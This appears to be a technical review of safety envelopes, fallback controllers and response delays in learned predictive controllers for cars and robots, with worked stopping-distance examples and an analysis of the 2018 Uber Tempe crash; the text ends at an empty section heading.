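# Safety envelopes and fallback behaviour for learned predictive controllers in emergencies

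## Learned predictive controllers, their internal state, and emergencies

A learned predictive controller chooses each action by forecasting its results, and it learns how to forecast, how to choose actions, or both from data. These controllers drive cars, fly drones, move robot arms and run chemical processes. They work well as long as the next few seconds resemble the data they learned from. An emergency is a sudden change in the machine, its sensors or its surroundings that leaves little time to avoid harm. This is when conditions are most likely to differ from that data and when a wrong forecast does the most harm. Engineers therefore give the learned controller a safety envelope, which is a boundary within which it may act freely. They also add a fallback controller, which is simpler or separately checked and takes over when the learned one is no longer trustworthy. Where the boundary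 should be set depends on how the predictive controller works.

### Model predictive control

The standard scheme is model predictive control, or MPC. At every time step, the controller estimates the machine's present state from the sensors and forecasts how that state would develop under candidate sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. It searches for the sequence that minimises its objective function without breaking any limit. It carries out only the first action of that sequence, then takes a new measurement and starts again, so that each measurement can correct the last forecast.

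Didier (2025), in *Safety, Stability and Performance in Learning-Based Control Using Predictive Control Methods*, gives the problem that the controller solves at each step. In lighter notation it reads:

> minimise over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁: ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + φ(xₙ)
>
> subject to: x₀ = x̂; xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, n−1; xₙ ∈ Ω

Here x̂ is the estimate of the present state, n is the horizon, xᵢ is the state forecast i steps ahead, and uᵢ is the action planned at that step. The model f takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The function ℓ gives the cost of one step, and φ gives a cost on the final state, which stands in for everything beyond the horizon. X contains the states that satisfy every limit, U contains the actions the machine can physically carry out, and the terminal set Ω contains the states in which the forecast has to end.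 For a car, x might hold position, speed and heading, and u might hold the steering and braking. The cost ℓ would penalise drifting out of the lane, and X would exclude every state in which the car overlaps another vehicle.

The safety argument depends on the terminal set Ω. Suppose that Ω lies inside X and that some simple control law keeps the state in Ω once it is there. The controller can then turn a workable plan for this step into one for the next by dropping the action just carried out and appending one action from the simple law. So the problem always has a solution if it had one at the start, and the machine never breaks a limit. Didier's proof assumes that the model f matches the real machine exactly, and the robust versions tolerate disturbances only up to a bound that the designer fixes in advance. A burst tyre makes the model inaccurate and very likely causes a disturbance larger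 than that bound.

Some controllers choose actions with a numerical optimiser and others by sampling. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes a robot-planning model that takes candidate actions in ordinary language and plans by sampling. The planner draws many action sequences, runs each through the model for the whole horizon, and scores it by the squared distance between the last forecast and the goal. This score measures only progress towards the goal, so any safety limit has to be added as another term or checked separately.

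### Where learning enters

The most direct use of learning is in the model f. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write f as the sum of a known part, usually from physics, and a learned part that accounts for whatever the known part misses. In one of their examples, a simulated car crosses bumpy ground under a speed limit, with measurements of the ground in some stretches and none in others. The learned part returns a forecast and a standard deviation. When the planner ignored the standard deviation, the car exceeded the limit. When it kept the forecast speed two standard deviations below the limit, there were fewer violations, but the car performed worse on the task. This margin is only as reliable as the standard deviation, and if the assumption about the shape of the ground is wrong, the same kind of model can give a wrong forecast with too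 small a standard deviation.

Learning can also replace the optimiser. An engineer runs a slow, careful MPC offline on many states, records the action it computes for each, and trains a network to reproduce those actions. The network computes an action much faster and in constant time, which Schoellig and colleagues name as a core reason for using it. But it makes no forecasts while the machine runs, because its weights encode only the results of the MPC's offline forecasts. In the plain version of this design, the network therefore produces no plan that engineers could inspect, and it has no constraint that could be tightened when the brakes weaken.

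A car's own motion is easier to forecast than the behaviour of other road users. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) therefore uses known equations for the car and a learned model for the surrounding road users. The model generates their motion step by step in response to each candidate trajectory, so edging into a gap produces a different forecast from waiting. According to Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025), a single learned component in the company's robotaxis also predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the vehicle, and supplies signals for validating those trajectories. One error in that component could therefore affect the forecast, the plan and part of the validation at once.

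A world model is a network that learns to forecast the machine and its surroundings jointly. It often represents them in a compressed code, called the latent state, rather than in physical units such as metres and seconds. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists the parts of TD-MPC, an influential design. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, a dynamics network forecasts the next latent state, and a reward network predicts the immediate reward. The developer also trains a policy and several value functions, which estimate an action's long-run return.

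*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a controller can use such a model to plan at run time, as in MPC, or a developer can use it as a simulator to train a policy that later acts without it. A flaw in the model affects the current plan in the first case and, in the second, behaviour that the policy learned long before the emergency.

Planning at run time is also slow. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls the computing load of repeated forecasts a major bottleneck for real-time use. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) adds that long forecasts from generative models drift from reality and can cause the optimiser to choose unsafe trajectories. The review's expected near-term uses are offline validation and low-speed shuttles and delivery vehicles.

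### What the controller remembers

Nearly all of these controllers carry internal state from one decision to the next. This state can be of several kinds, and a controller may hold all of them at once.

The most basic part of the internal state is the state estimate x̂. Control theory often assumes that the sensors measure the whole state. Didier makes this assumption but notes that real systems have to reconstruct the state from partial and noisy measurements. The usual algorithms combine the newest reading with the previous estimate. A road vehicle also keeps object tracks, a running list of the other road users with the position and speed of each. Measuring a cyclist's speed by camera takes several images, because a single image shows only where the cyclist is.

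Recurrent networks, including those inside some world models, have a memory, which is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and that engineers cannot easily interpret. Schoellig and colleagues stress that designers who use such networks have to analyse how this memory evolves over time. For some types of recurrent network, researchers have found conditions under which the influence of the memory's starting value fades and a bounded disturbance has only a bounded effect.

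Adapted parameters are also a form of memory, but they change more slowly. Didier's examples are the friction of an unfamiliar road and the unknown weight of a delivery drone's package, which a controller can re-estimate as it operates. The last form of memory is the previous plan. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the starting guess for the next search, and the terminal-set argument above builds each new plan from the old one.

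### Safe now and still recoverable

Take a car that travels at v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at a = 6 m/s² after a delay of τ = 0.5 s. The car covers vτ = 7.5 m during the delay and v²/(2a) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs

> D = vτ + v²/(2a) = 26.25 m.

Now suppose the obstacle is 20 m ahead. The car has hit nothing and is breaking no limit. If it braked fully now, it would stop with 1.25 m to spare. Under the fallback, which has a half-second delay, the car would start braking 12.5 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 8.7 m/s, roughly 1.6 s from now. Whether the car is safe now depends on which of three sets is used to define safety.

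The *safe set* X contains the states that break no limit at this moment. The car stays in it until the impact.

A *controlled invariant set* is a subset C of the safe set in which every state has an available action that keeps the next state in C. Formally, for every x ∈ C there is a u ∈ U with f(x, u) ∈ C. A good enough controller can keep the machine in C, and so within its limits, forever. At 20 m the car is still in such a set, because braking immediately would keep it within its limits.

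Each fallback has its own *recoverable set*, the states from which it can still reach a safe resting condition without breaking a limit on the way. At 20 m, the car is no longer in this set.

Lunardi and colleagues consider the states from which some sequence of M actions brings a robot to rest without leaving X. This set is controlled invariant, because a robot at rest in a stable posture can stay there. The recoverable set is constructed the same way, except that the fallback dictates the actions. It is therefore never larger than the largest controlled invariant set, and usually smaller. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this observation about fixed backup policies in general, and calls the states outside the largest controlled invariant set the inevitable failure set. With the obstacle 15 m ahead and no room to steer,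 the car would be in that set, because it would need 18.75 m to stop even if it braked without delay.

Steering produces the same gap between the present and the future. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a car whose steering angle fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second. It does not leave the road then, but it may reach a state from which leaving the road is unavoidable. (The vocabulary in this literature is treacherous. Many authors, Didier among them, use "safe set" for a controlled invariant set, while Zheng and colleagues keep it for the states that break no limit now.)

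The safety envelope should therefore lie inside the recoverable set of the fallback that will take over. For the car, this means a gap of at least 26.25 m at 15 m/s or, if the gap is 20 m, a speed of at most about 12.8 m/s. A fallback that can also swerve into an empty lane may recover from states from which braking alone cannot, and one that reacts more slowly needs more room.

### An emergency as a change of mode

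So far we have assumed that the model, the limits and the sensors stay the same. Zheng and colleagues treat an emergency as a jump in a discrete variable, the mode σ, for instance from "intact" to "burst tyre". The dynamics f(x, u; σ), the safe set X(σ) and the sensor reading y = h(x; σ) all depend on σ, so a jump can change any of them. Small sensor noise is not an emergency in this sense, because it leaves the mode unchanged.

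A change in the dynamics can make a recoverable state unrecoverable, even if the car's position and speed stay the same. If a slippery patch halves the available braking to 3 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 26.25 m to 45 m, and a car 40 m from a stationary lorry can no longer stop in time.

Some emergencies change the limits but not the machine's dynamics. When a parked van hides part of a crossing, the car brakes and steers as before, but the planner has to remove from the safe set the positions that a hidden pedestrian could make dangerous. A sensor fault may leave both the dynamics and the limits unchanged but corrupt the state estimate x̂, so that the planner starts from the wrong state. A collision can change the dynamics and the limits and corrupt x̂ at the same time.

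The description has two limits. First, it covers only what Zheng and colleagues call "known unknowns", events whose form the designer could foresee even if their timing was uncertain. An out-of-distribution event, one unlike a learned component's training data, may fit none of the listed modes, and the learned model will still return a forecast. Second, if the system detects the new mode only after the state has entered the inevitable failure set, no reaction can prevent the failure.

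Engineers hold five main views on how to keep a learned controller recoverable. The first is to keep a simpler controller on standby, which takes over when a runtime monitor detects that the machine is close to the edge of its envelope. The second is to put a safety filter between the controller and the machine, which passes safe commands and changes or replaces the rest. The third is to have the controller plan for emergencies in advance, so that every plan leaves an escape option available. The fourth is to train the learned controller itself to recover from faults and surprises. The fifth is to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot continue its trip, and to call for human help.

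## Why the response can come too late

In the braking example, the fallback's half-second delay costs the car 7.5 m, and each extra 0.1 s adds 1.5 m. Suppose the obstacle appears exactly 26.25 m ahead, so that the car can just stop. If braking then starts Δτ later than planned, the car is short of room by vΔτ metres and hits the obstacle at

> √(2a · vΔτ).

An extra 0.1 s of delay gives an impact speed of √18 ≈ 4.2 m/s (15 km/h), and an extra 0.2 s gives 6 m/s (22 km/h). The first lost tenth of a second therefore turns a stop into a collision and adds more to the impact speed than the next one.

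The half-second is the sum of several delays. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly short delays use up the room.

| Stage | What has to happen | Delay | Travel at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A sensor takes a reading that contains the event | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Accumulating evidence | Perception combines several readings into a position and a speed | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
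| Forecasting | The model forecasts how the scene will develop | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Optimising | The planner searches for actions that respect the limits | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Confirming | A monitor checks that the alarm is real | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
| Acting | The brakes build up pressure | 0.15 s | 2.25 m |

Sensing and acting take about as long in an emergency as in normal driving. The four stages between them can take longer when the event is unexpected, because they rely on earlier readings, earlier plans or training data. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco braked too late to avoid a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

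### When the optimiser misses its deadline

An MPC optimiser starts from a guess and improves it in repeated steps, called iterations, until the plan satisfies every limit and further changes hardly lower the cost. For the nonlinear problems that arise in driving, designers rarely know in advance how many iterations the optimiser will need. On an ordinary drive it needs few, because it can start from the previous plan, shifted by one time step, which is already nearly right.

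Suppose a lorry sheds its load 30 m ahead. The previous plan runs straight through the load, so the optimiser starts from a guess that breaks the limits. The best new plan may pass the load on the left and another good one on the right, but small changes to the old plan may lead to neither. This cycle therefore needs the most search iterations, although it has the least time to run them.

A sudden change can also mean that no plan exists. The terminal-set argument holds only while the limits and the dynamics stay the same. If the load lands so close that the car is already in the inevitable failure set, no sequence of actions satisfies the constraints, and the problem is infeasible. When time runs out, the controller may be unable to distinguish a slow search from an infeasible problem, since it has no acceptable plan in either case. More computing time helps only with the slow search. For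 the infeasible problem, the designer has to decide beforehand which limits may be relaxed, for instance by replacing a hard limit with a heavy penalty. Emam and Gerdts (2025), in *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, warn that such softening makes the problem easier to solve but can undermine safety.

Their own planner approaches the hard problem gradually. It first plans as if the road were free of obstacles, then narrows the permitted corridor in stages until the corridor excludes every obstacle, and uses each solution as the starting guess for the next stage. If the optimiser runs out of time, the car has three fallbacks:

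- It can follow the last plan that the unfinished search produced, provided that this plan passes a separate safety check.
- It can follow the rest of the previous cycle's plan, corrected for the small difference between the car's forecast state and its actual one.
- It can follow a stopping plan, which a second optimiser computes in parallel.

Emam and Gerdts tested these ideas on a simulated car that had to weave between two stationary obstacles. They capped the optimiser at 30 iterations to imitate a deadline. Plain MPC failed the first time the car reached its dynamic limits. The version that reused the previous plan managed both turns but got stuck at the bottleneck between the obstacles. The staged search completed the course smoothly, with a mean computing time of 24 ms per cycle. The version with the stopping plan also completed it by braking repeatedly, with a mean of 45 ms. In an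 overtaking test with plenty of room, all the versions succeeded.

These obstacles did not appear suddenly, which matters when choosing a fallback. The previous cycle's plan is weakest after a surprise, because the optimiser made it for a road without the new obstacle. A plan from the unfinished search may still ignore part of the obstacle, so the safety check has to catch the error. The stopping plan depends least on earlier cycles, but it took about 20 ms to compute on average and works only if a stop is still possible. The mean times also do not show how long the slowest cycle takes, which determines whether the controller ever misses a deadline.

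Some planners add to the problem by tying the car to a reference path computed earlier. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Spatial Envelope MPC* that this path may become poor or impossible to follow once the car deviates from its plan. Their controller uses no reference path and optimises steering and speed together within the drivable area. They tested it in racing, off-road driving and emergency collision avoidance. This design avoids relying on an outdated path, but the optimiser still has to finish in time.

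A network that imitates an optimiser or a human driver has no search to finish. Its delays come from what it has learned.

### Policies that repeat what they just did

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a one-minute recording, with ten actions a second, shows a driver waiting half a minute at a red light and then driving off. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action gets only one of 599 predictions wrong, but if it controlled a car, it would never leave the light. On an open road, the same shortcut would keep the car at speed when a child runs out in front of it.

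Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, from one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the training data, a car that was standing still usually stayed still, so the network learned to associate low speed with no throttle. The researchers counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, because more recordings of the same routine strengthened the association. On most tasks, the network performed best when trained on 10 hours of driving rather than 100.

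To reduce freezing, the researchers trained the network to predict the car's speed as well as its controls. This pushed the network to rely less on the speedometer and more on visual cues about speed, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It hardly changed in moderate traffic (54% to 56%), and some cars still froze.

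The speedometer reading was that network's only information about the past. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied imitation policies that also receive past observations. They used six simulated robots, hid the velocities, and gave each policy two successive observations from which to infer the motion. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine actions. For all six robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopper, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was about one-eighth of the error for the expert's. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn.

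To stop the policy from copying its previous action, researchers trained an opposing network to recover that action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The opposing network also received the next action, so the policy was not penalised for keeping information that the two actions share. The researchers also penalised the total amount of information in the features. A two-legged walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for its expert.

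Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out roughly when training favours copying. Let ε be the fraction of moments at which the expert's action cannot be predicted from the actions before it. Suppose that a copying policy makes an error of 1 at each of these moments and none elsewhere, so that its average error is ε. The policy that would perform best in the world also has some average error e on the recordings, because it never matches the expert exactly. Training prefers the copying policy to that one whenever

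> ε < e.

During long stretches of steady driving, the correct action rarely changes, so a controller can copy its previous action with little training error. Emergencies are among the rarest moments of change, so they contribute almost nothing to the training error that could discourage copying. The remedy was to give moments of change more weight in training, identifying them by where a copying policy made errors.

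In CARLA's dense traffic, a policy that received the current image and the speed completed 42.7% of its trips. Adding a history of six earlier images reduced this to 33.0%, and the new weighting raised it to 43.4%. Without the speed, the policy completed 9.2% of its trips with one image, 25.7% with the history, and 36.8% with the history and the weighting. So discarding the history is a good remedy only if the sensors already supply the information it would have provided. In one test, the unweighted policy with a history drove straight into a slow car, while the weighted policy braked. However, a policy with too much weight on the rare moments sometimes failed to keep its lane.

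A planner that copies its past motion can score well on ordinary test recordings, because the future in them mostly continues the past. To make copying easier to detect, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, took one second of real driving from Waymo's public dataset and paired it with several possible destinations, such as a left turn or a lane change. A planner that only extrapolates its history cannot reach them all. They report that adding reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and penalises collisions, made the planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. But the planner knows its destination from the start, so the benchmark does not test how it responds when the road changes without notice, as it does in an emergency.

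Work in 2026 has concentrated on what the policy keeps in memory. *BPP* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick out the meaningful moments in a robot's history, and *Workspace Models* (2026) compresses the history into a small memory. *MOON* (2026) examines robots that navigate by camera and written instructions. Once such a robot has strayed from its route and has to change course, the images it has retained become harmful. Most of the harm remained when the experimenters replaced those images with copies of the current one or with noise. This suggests that the stored content is only part of the cause, so choosing better images may not be enough. *MOON* leaves the policy unchanged and clears the history after an alarm, so its response cannot come before the alarm.

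### Forecasts that average different futures

A forecast can also be late because it merges several possible futures into one. If a model is trained to minimise squared error and the outcome is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest expected error is the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, even if that value never occurs.

A cyclist may ride straight on or swerve 2 m to the left around a pothole. If the probability of a swerve is p, a forecast that averages the two futures places the cyclist 2p metres to the left. If the car's path is clear as long as the cyclist moves over by less than 1 m, the averaged forecast shows no conflict until p reaches 0.5. A planner that receives both futures with their probabilities could start to slow down at p = 0.1. If the cyclist's movements take 0.3 s to raise p from 0.1 to 0.5, a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 m further with the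 averaged forecast before it starts to slow down.

Many current forecasters avoid this by returning several trajectories. The forecaster Zhou and colleagues started from returns six, each covering the next eight seconds. The planner still needs a probability threshold below which it can ignore a dangerous trajectory.

Averaging causes problems for plans too. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a robot whose current plan passes above an obstacle while its newest plan passes below. Blending the two makes the motion less abrupt but produces poor actions, since the middle course leads towards the obstacle. Jumping from one plan to the other requires violent acceleration. Keeping to one plan for a while avoids both problems, but the robot cannot respond to anything new during that time.

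### Committing to a block of actions

Many robot policies now predict a block of future actions, carry out part of it, and only then use a new observation to compute the next block. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal et al., 2026) traces the method's popularity to the breakthrough results of two imitation-learning systems, ACT and Diffusion Policy, in robot manipulation. Leading systems act for as long as 0.5 to 1 s before they use a new observation. A car at 15 m/s would travel up to 15 m in that time.

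Slow computation is one reason controllers produce commands in blocks. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that these models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motion, typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds per block. Black and colleagues cite a model with seven billion parameters that took 321 ms on a data-centre processor even after its developers had optimised it for speed. A robot that needs a command every 20 ms has to use commands from an earlier block while the next one is being computed.

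Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derived the reaction time that follows from this. Let L be the time needed to compute a block and E the time for which the robot executes it before the next computation starts. Assume that the robot keeps moving while it computes. If an event happens just before a computation starts, the response comes after L. If it happens just after, the event has to wait for the next computation, and the response comes after L + E. Events occur at random moments, so the reaction time is spread evenly between these limits, with a mean of

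> L + E/2.

If the robot stands still during each computation, the mean rises to 1.5L + E/2. Letting it move therefore reduces the mean by only L/2.

For π0.5, a widely used robot policy, on a consumer graphics card, L was 303 ms and E was 333 ms, giving a mean of 470 ms and a worst case of about 640 ms. Such policies start from random noise and refine the whole block of actions, usually in ten steps, before the robot can begin. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest actions need less refinement, so their method finishes the first action in one step and sends it to the robot while still refining the rest. This cut the mean to 372 ms. For another policy, X-VLA, on the same card, the mean fell from 600 to 229 ms. With that reduction, the car in the example would travel about 5.6 m less before responding. A robot arm using the faster method also did better at table tennis, whereas the arm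 that paused to compute failed to respond to incoming balls at all.

Other methods leave the delay in place and try to make it harmless. The real-time chunking of Black and colleagues freezes the actions that the robot will carry out before the new block is ready, and generates the rest of the block to follow on smoothly from them. With this method a robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 ms. In an emergency, however, the robot still carries out the frozen actions, and the method also pulls the actions after them towards the old block, though less strongly for later actions. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the robot will be when the new block begins and plans from there. This corrects for the robot's own motion, which can be predicted from its commands, but not for a person who steps in front of it during the computation. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution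 Alignment* (2026) argues that such methods lose reactivity, and trains the policy to recover the wider range of actions that the original model would have proposed.

A faster computation does not always produce a better response. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, adapted several of these methods to π0.5 and had a robot pick cubes from a conveyor belt. In one comparison with the same number of actions per block, policies that paused to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, and those that kept moving succeeded in 60 to 75%. But real-time chunking matched *FASTER* despite having a longer delay, because a fresh action helps only if the robot can follow it without a jump. A more heavily trained version of the policy did worse when it replanned often. It barely moved at the start of each block, so each new observation looked almost the same as the last and led to the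 same slow start. There were only 15 to 20 trials per setting, and the fastest belt moved at 5 cm/s, so the results are weak evidence about violent events.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the blocks mainly make up for a short memory. A human demonstrator pauses, makes several attempts and changes plan for reasons that the last two images do not show. A policy given only those images has no record of how long it has paused or which plan it was following, so if it replans at every step it may pause forever. In a simulated furniture task, policies trained on human demonstrations did best with blocks of intermediate length. When the experimenters replaced the human with a scripted expert that needed no memory, replanning at every step worked best. When they added hidden pauses and counts to the script, intermediate blocks worked best again.

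Longer memory removed most of the need for blocks of actions. With 16 or 20 past images, the policy trained on human demonstrations did best when it replanned after every one or two actions. This appears to contradict the copycat experiments, in which more history made policies worse. The amount and variety of data may explain part of the difference. When trained on 200 demonstrations from the scripted expert with hidden pauses, long-memory policies still did poorly if they replanned very often. With 1,000 demonstrations, they reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy. In the driving experiments, extra hours of data added mostly routine driving. None of the furniture or kitchen tasks contained a sudden event, so it is still unclear whether a long memory speeds up or slows down an emergency response.

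### False alarms and delay

The confirming stage is the only one that designers lengthen on purpose. A monitor that acts on every sign of danger is fast, but dangerous events are rare and misleading readings are common. In a hypothetical case with 100 false alarms for every true one, a car that braked hard at each alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

A common remedy is a persistence check, which lets an alarm through only if it lasts for a set time. If a 1 s check removes 99% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, half of the remaining alarms are real. But the car travels another 15 m during the check, which raises the stopping distance from 26.25 m to 41.25 m. A car that could have stopped for an obstacle 30 m ahead now hits it at 11.6 m/s (42 km/h). Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, similarly suppressed braking for one second before it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

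How long the check must last depends on how likely an error is to persist from one reading to the next. If each new reading independently had a one-in-ten chance of repeating the error, two further readings would remove 99% of false alarms. At ten readings a second, they would take 0.2 s, or 3 m of travel. But errors tend to persist, since a reflection that causes a false alarm now will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. If it takes ten readings to remove 99%, each reading removes only about 37% of the remaining false alarms. A different kind of sensor, which does not share the camera's errors, can then confirm or rule out the hazard sooner than more images from the same camera.

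The car can also brake gently while it waits. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the one-second check and fully afterwards, it stops in about 35.6 m and recovers more than a third of the lost distance, but every false alarm also slows the car slightly.

The signal that triggers the alarm matters as much as the waiting time. Li and colleagues tested a method that generates several candidate blocks and replans early when they differ widely. It never beat the best fixed schedule. The candidates differed when several actions were equally good, so replanning from a new image changed nothing. When the policy was confident, they were similar even if the object was about to move away. Generating the candidates also delayed the next block.

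A learned driving policy trades collisions against unnecessary stops even if it has no separate monitor. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. One braked less readily and hit other vehicles more often. The other crashed less but tended to stop when there was no hazard, and it ran out of time on more trips.

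## Loss of internal state and how it is restored

A controller can respond in time and still act badly if it has lost its internal state. This can happen when the processor restarts, a sensor drops out, or a rule deletes old data. An abnormal reading can also corrupt a state that is otherwise intact. The harm depends largely on how long the state takes to rebuild. A usable estimate of a pedestrian's speed takes about half a second, while a reliable estimate of the insulin in a patient's body can take five hours.

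### Object tracks

To forecast where a pedestrian will be, a planner needs a velocity. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and cameras give only positions, so the software has to work out the velocity from the track. Suppose each position has a random error with standard deviation σ. A velocity computed from two readings Δt apart contains the errors of both, and its standard deviation is

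> √2 · σ / Δt.

With σ = 0.1 m and readings 0.1 s apart, this error is about 1.4 m/s, which is walking speed, so the software cannot reliably tell a person standing at the kerb from one stepping off it. With readings 0.5 s apart, the error falls to about 0.28 m/s. Fitting a line through all six readings in that half-second reduces it only slightly further, to 0.24 m/s, so most of the improvement comes from the longer wait.

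Over a two-second forecast, a velocity error of 1.4 m/s misplaces a pedestrian by 2.8 m, most of a lane's width, while an error of 0.28 m/s misplaces them by less than 0.6 m. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m while the tracker collects half a second of readings. If the software keeps deleting the track, the tracker has to start collecting again each time, and its velocity estimate may never settle.

### The Tempe crash

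On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself in the right-hand lane at 72 km/h. The pedestrian was pushing her bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The safety operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards a mobile phone. The table below condenses the timeline of the last seconds, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

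| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Forecast path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
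| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it on the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
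| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software forecast an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could extrapolate the pedestrian's measured velocity as long as the label stayed the same. The software never labelled this woman a pedestrian, and whenever her label changed, it ignored her previous positions in the next forecast.

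The lost history explains only part of the error. From 2.5 to 1.5 s before impact the label remained "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of history, but it still forecast that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed her measured movement across the road. When the label then changed back to "unknown", the software treated her as stationary, so there seemed to be room to pass on the right. But she was walking towards the right, and 0.3 s later passing there was no longer possible.

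From this point, braking rules determined the outcome. The engineers had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk). In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Nothing alerted the operator when this second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

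The speeds in the table show how much each part mattered. At 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within its ordinary limits, so a correct forecast at that moment would have let it stop in time. At 1.2 s, about 22 m remained. NTSB reports that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Immediate full braking would have stopped it in about 21 m, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

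Removing the one-second suppression alone would have helped much less. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. The car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63.

The changing labels and wrong paths were failures of perception and prediction, but engineers had written the rules that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history and limited the goals the system could assign her. Action suppression, the jerk limit and the rule against full braking when a collision was unavoidable were also design choices. The operator was supposed to compensate for these weaknesses. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radars could interfere with Uber's and the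 brake module could not prioritise commands from two systems.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber changed most of this. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its label changed and could forecast that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and worked with Volvo on which system's command should take priority.

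Uber then ran the crash data through software from September 2018. In this simulation, the software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 s before it, which prevented the crash. The software had changed in several ways, including a classifier that now labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it tested at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), whereas the car in Tempe had approached the pedestrian at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

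Keeping an object's history when its label changes is a simple repair, but it works only if the object already has a history. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has none, and after a restart every track is new. In the 2023 crash in San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian it had struck. Until a new estimate settles, the planner can keep a wider margin around the object. If it allows for two standard deviations of velocity error, the margin for a forecast two seconds ahead is 5.7 m after the first pair of readings, taken 0.1 s apart. With readings 0.5 s apart, the margin shrinks to 1.1 m. A wider margin makes the car brake for many people who were never going to cross. If the person is already close, it may also leave the optimiser with no acceptable plan.

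### Restarting from a checkpoint

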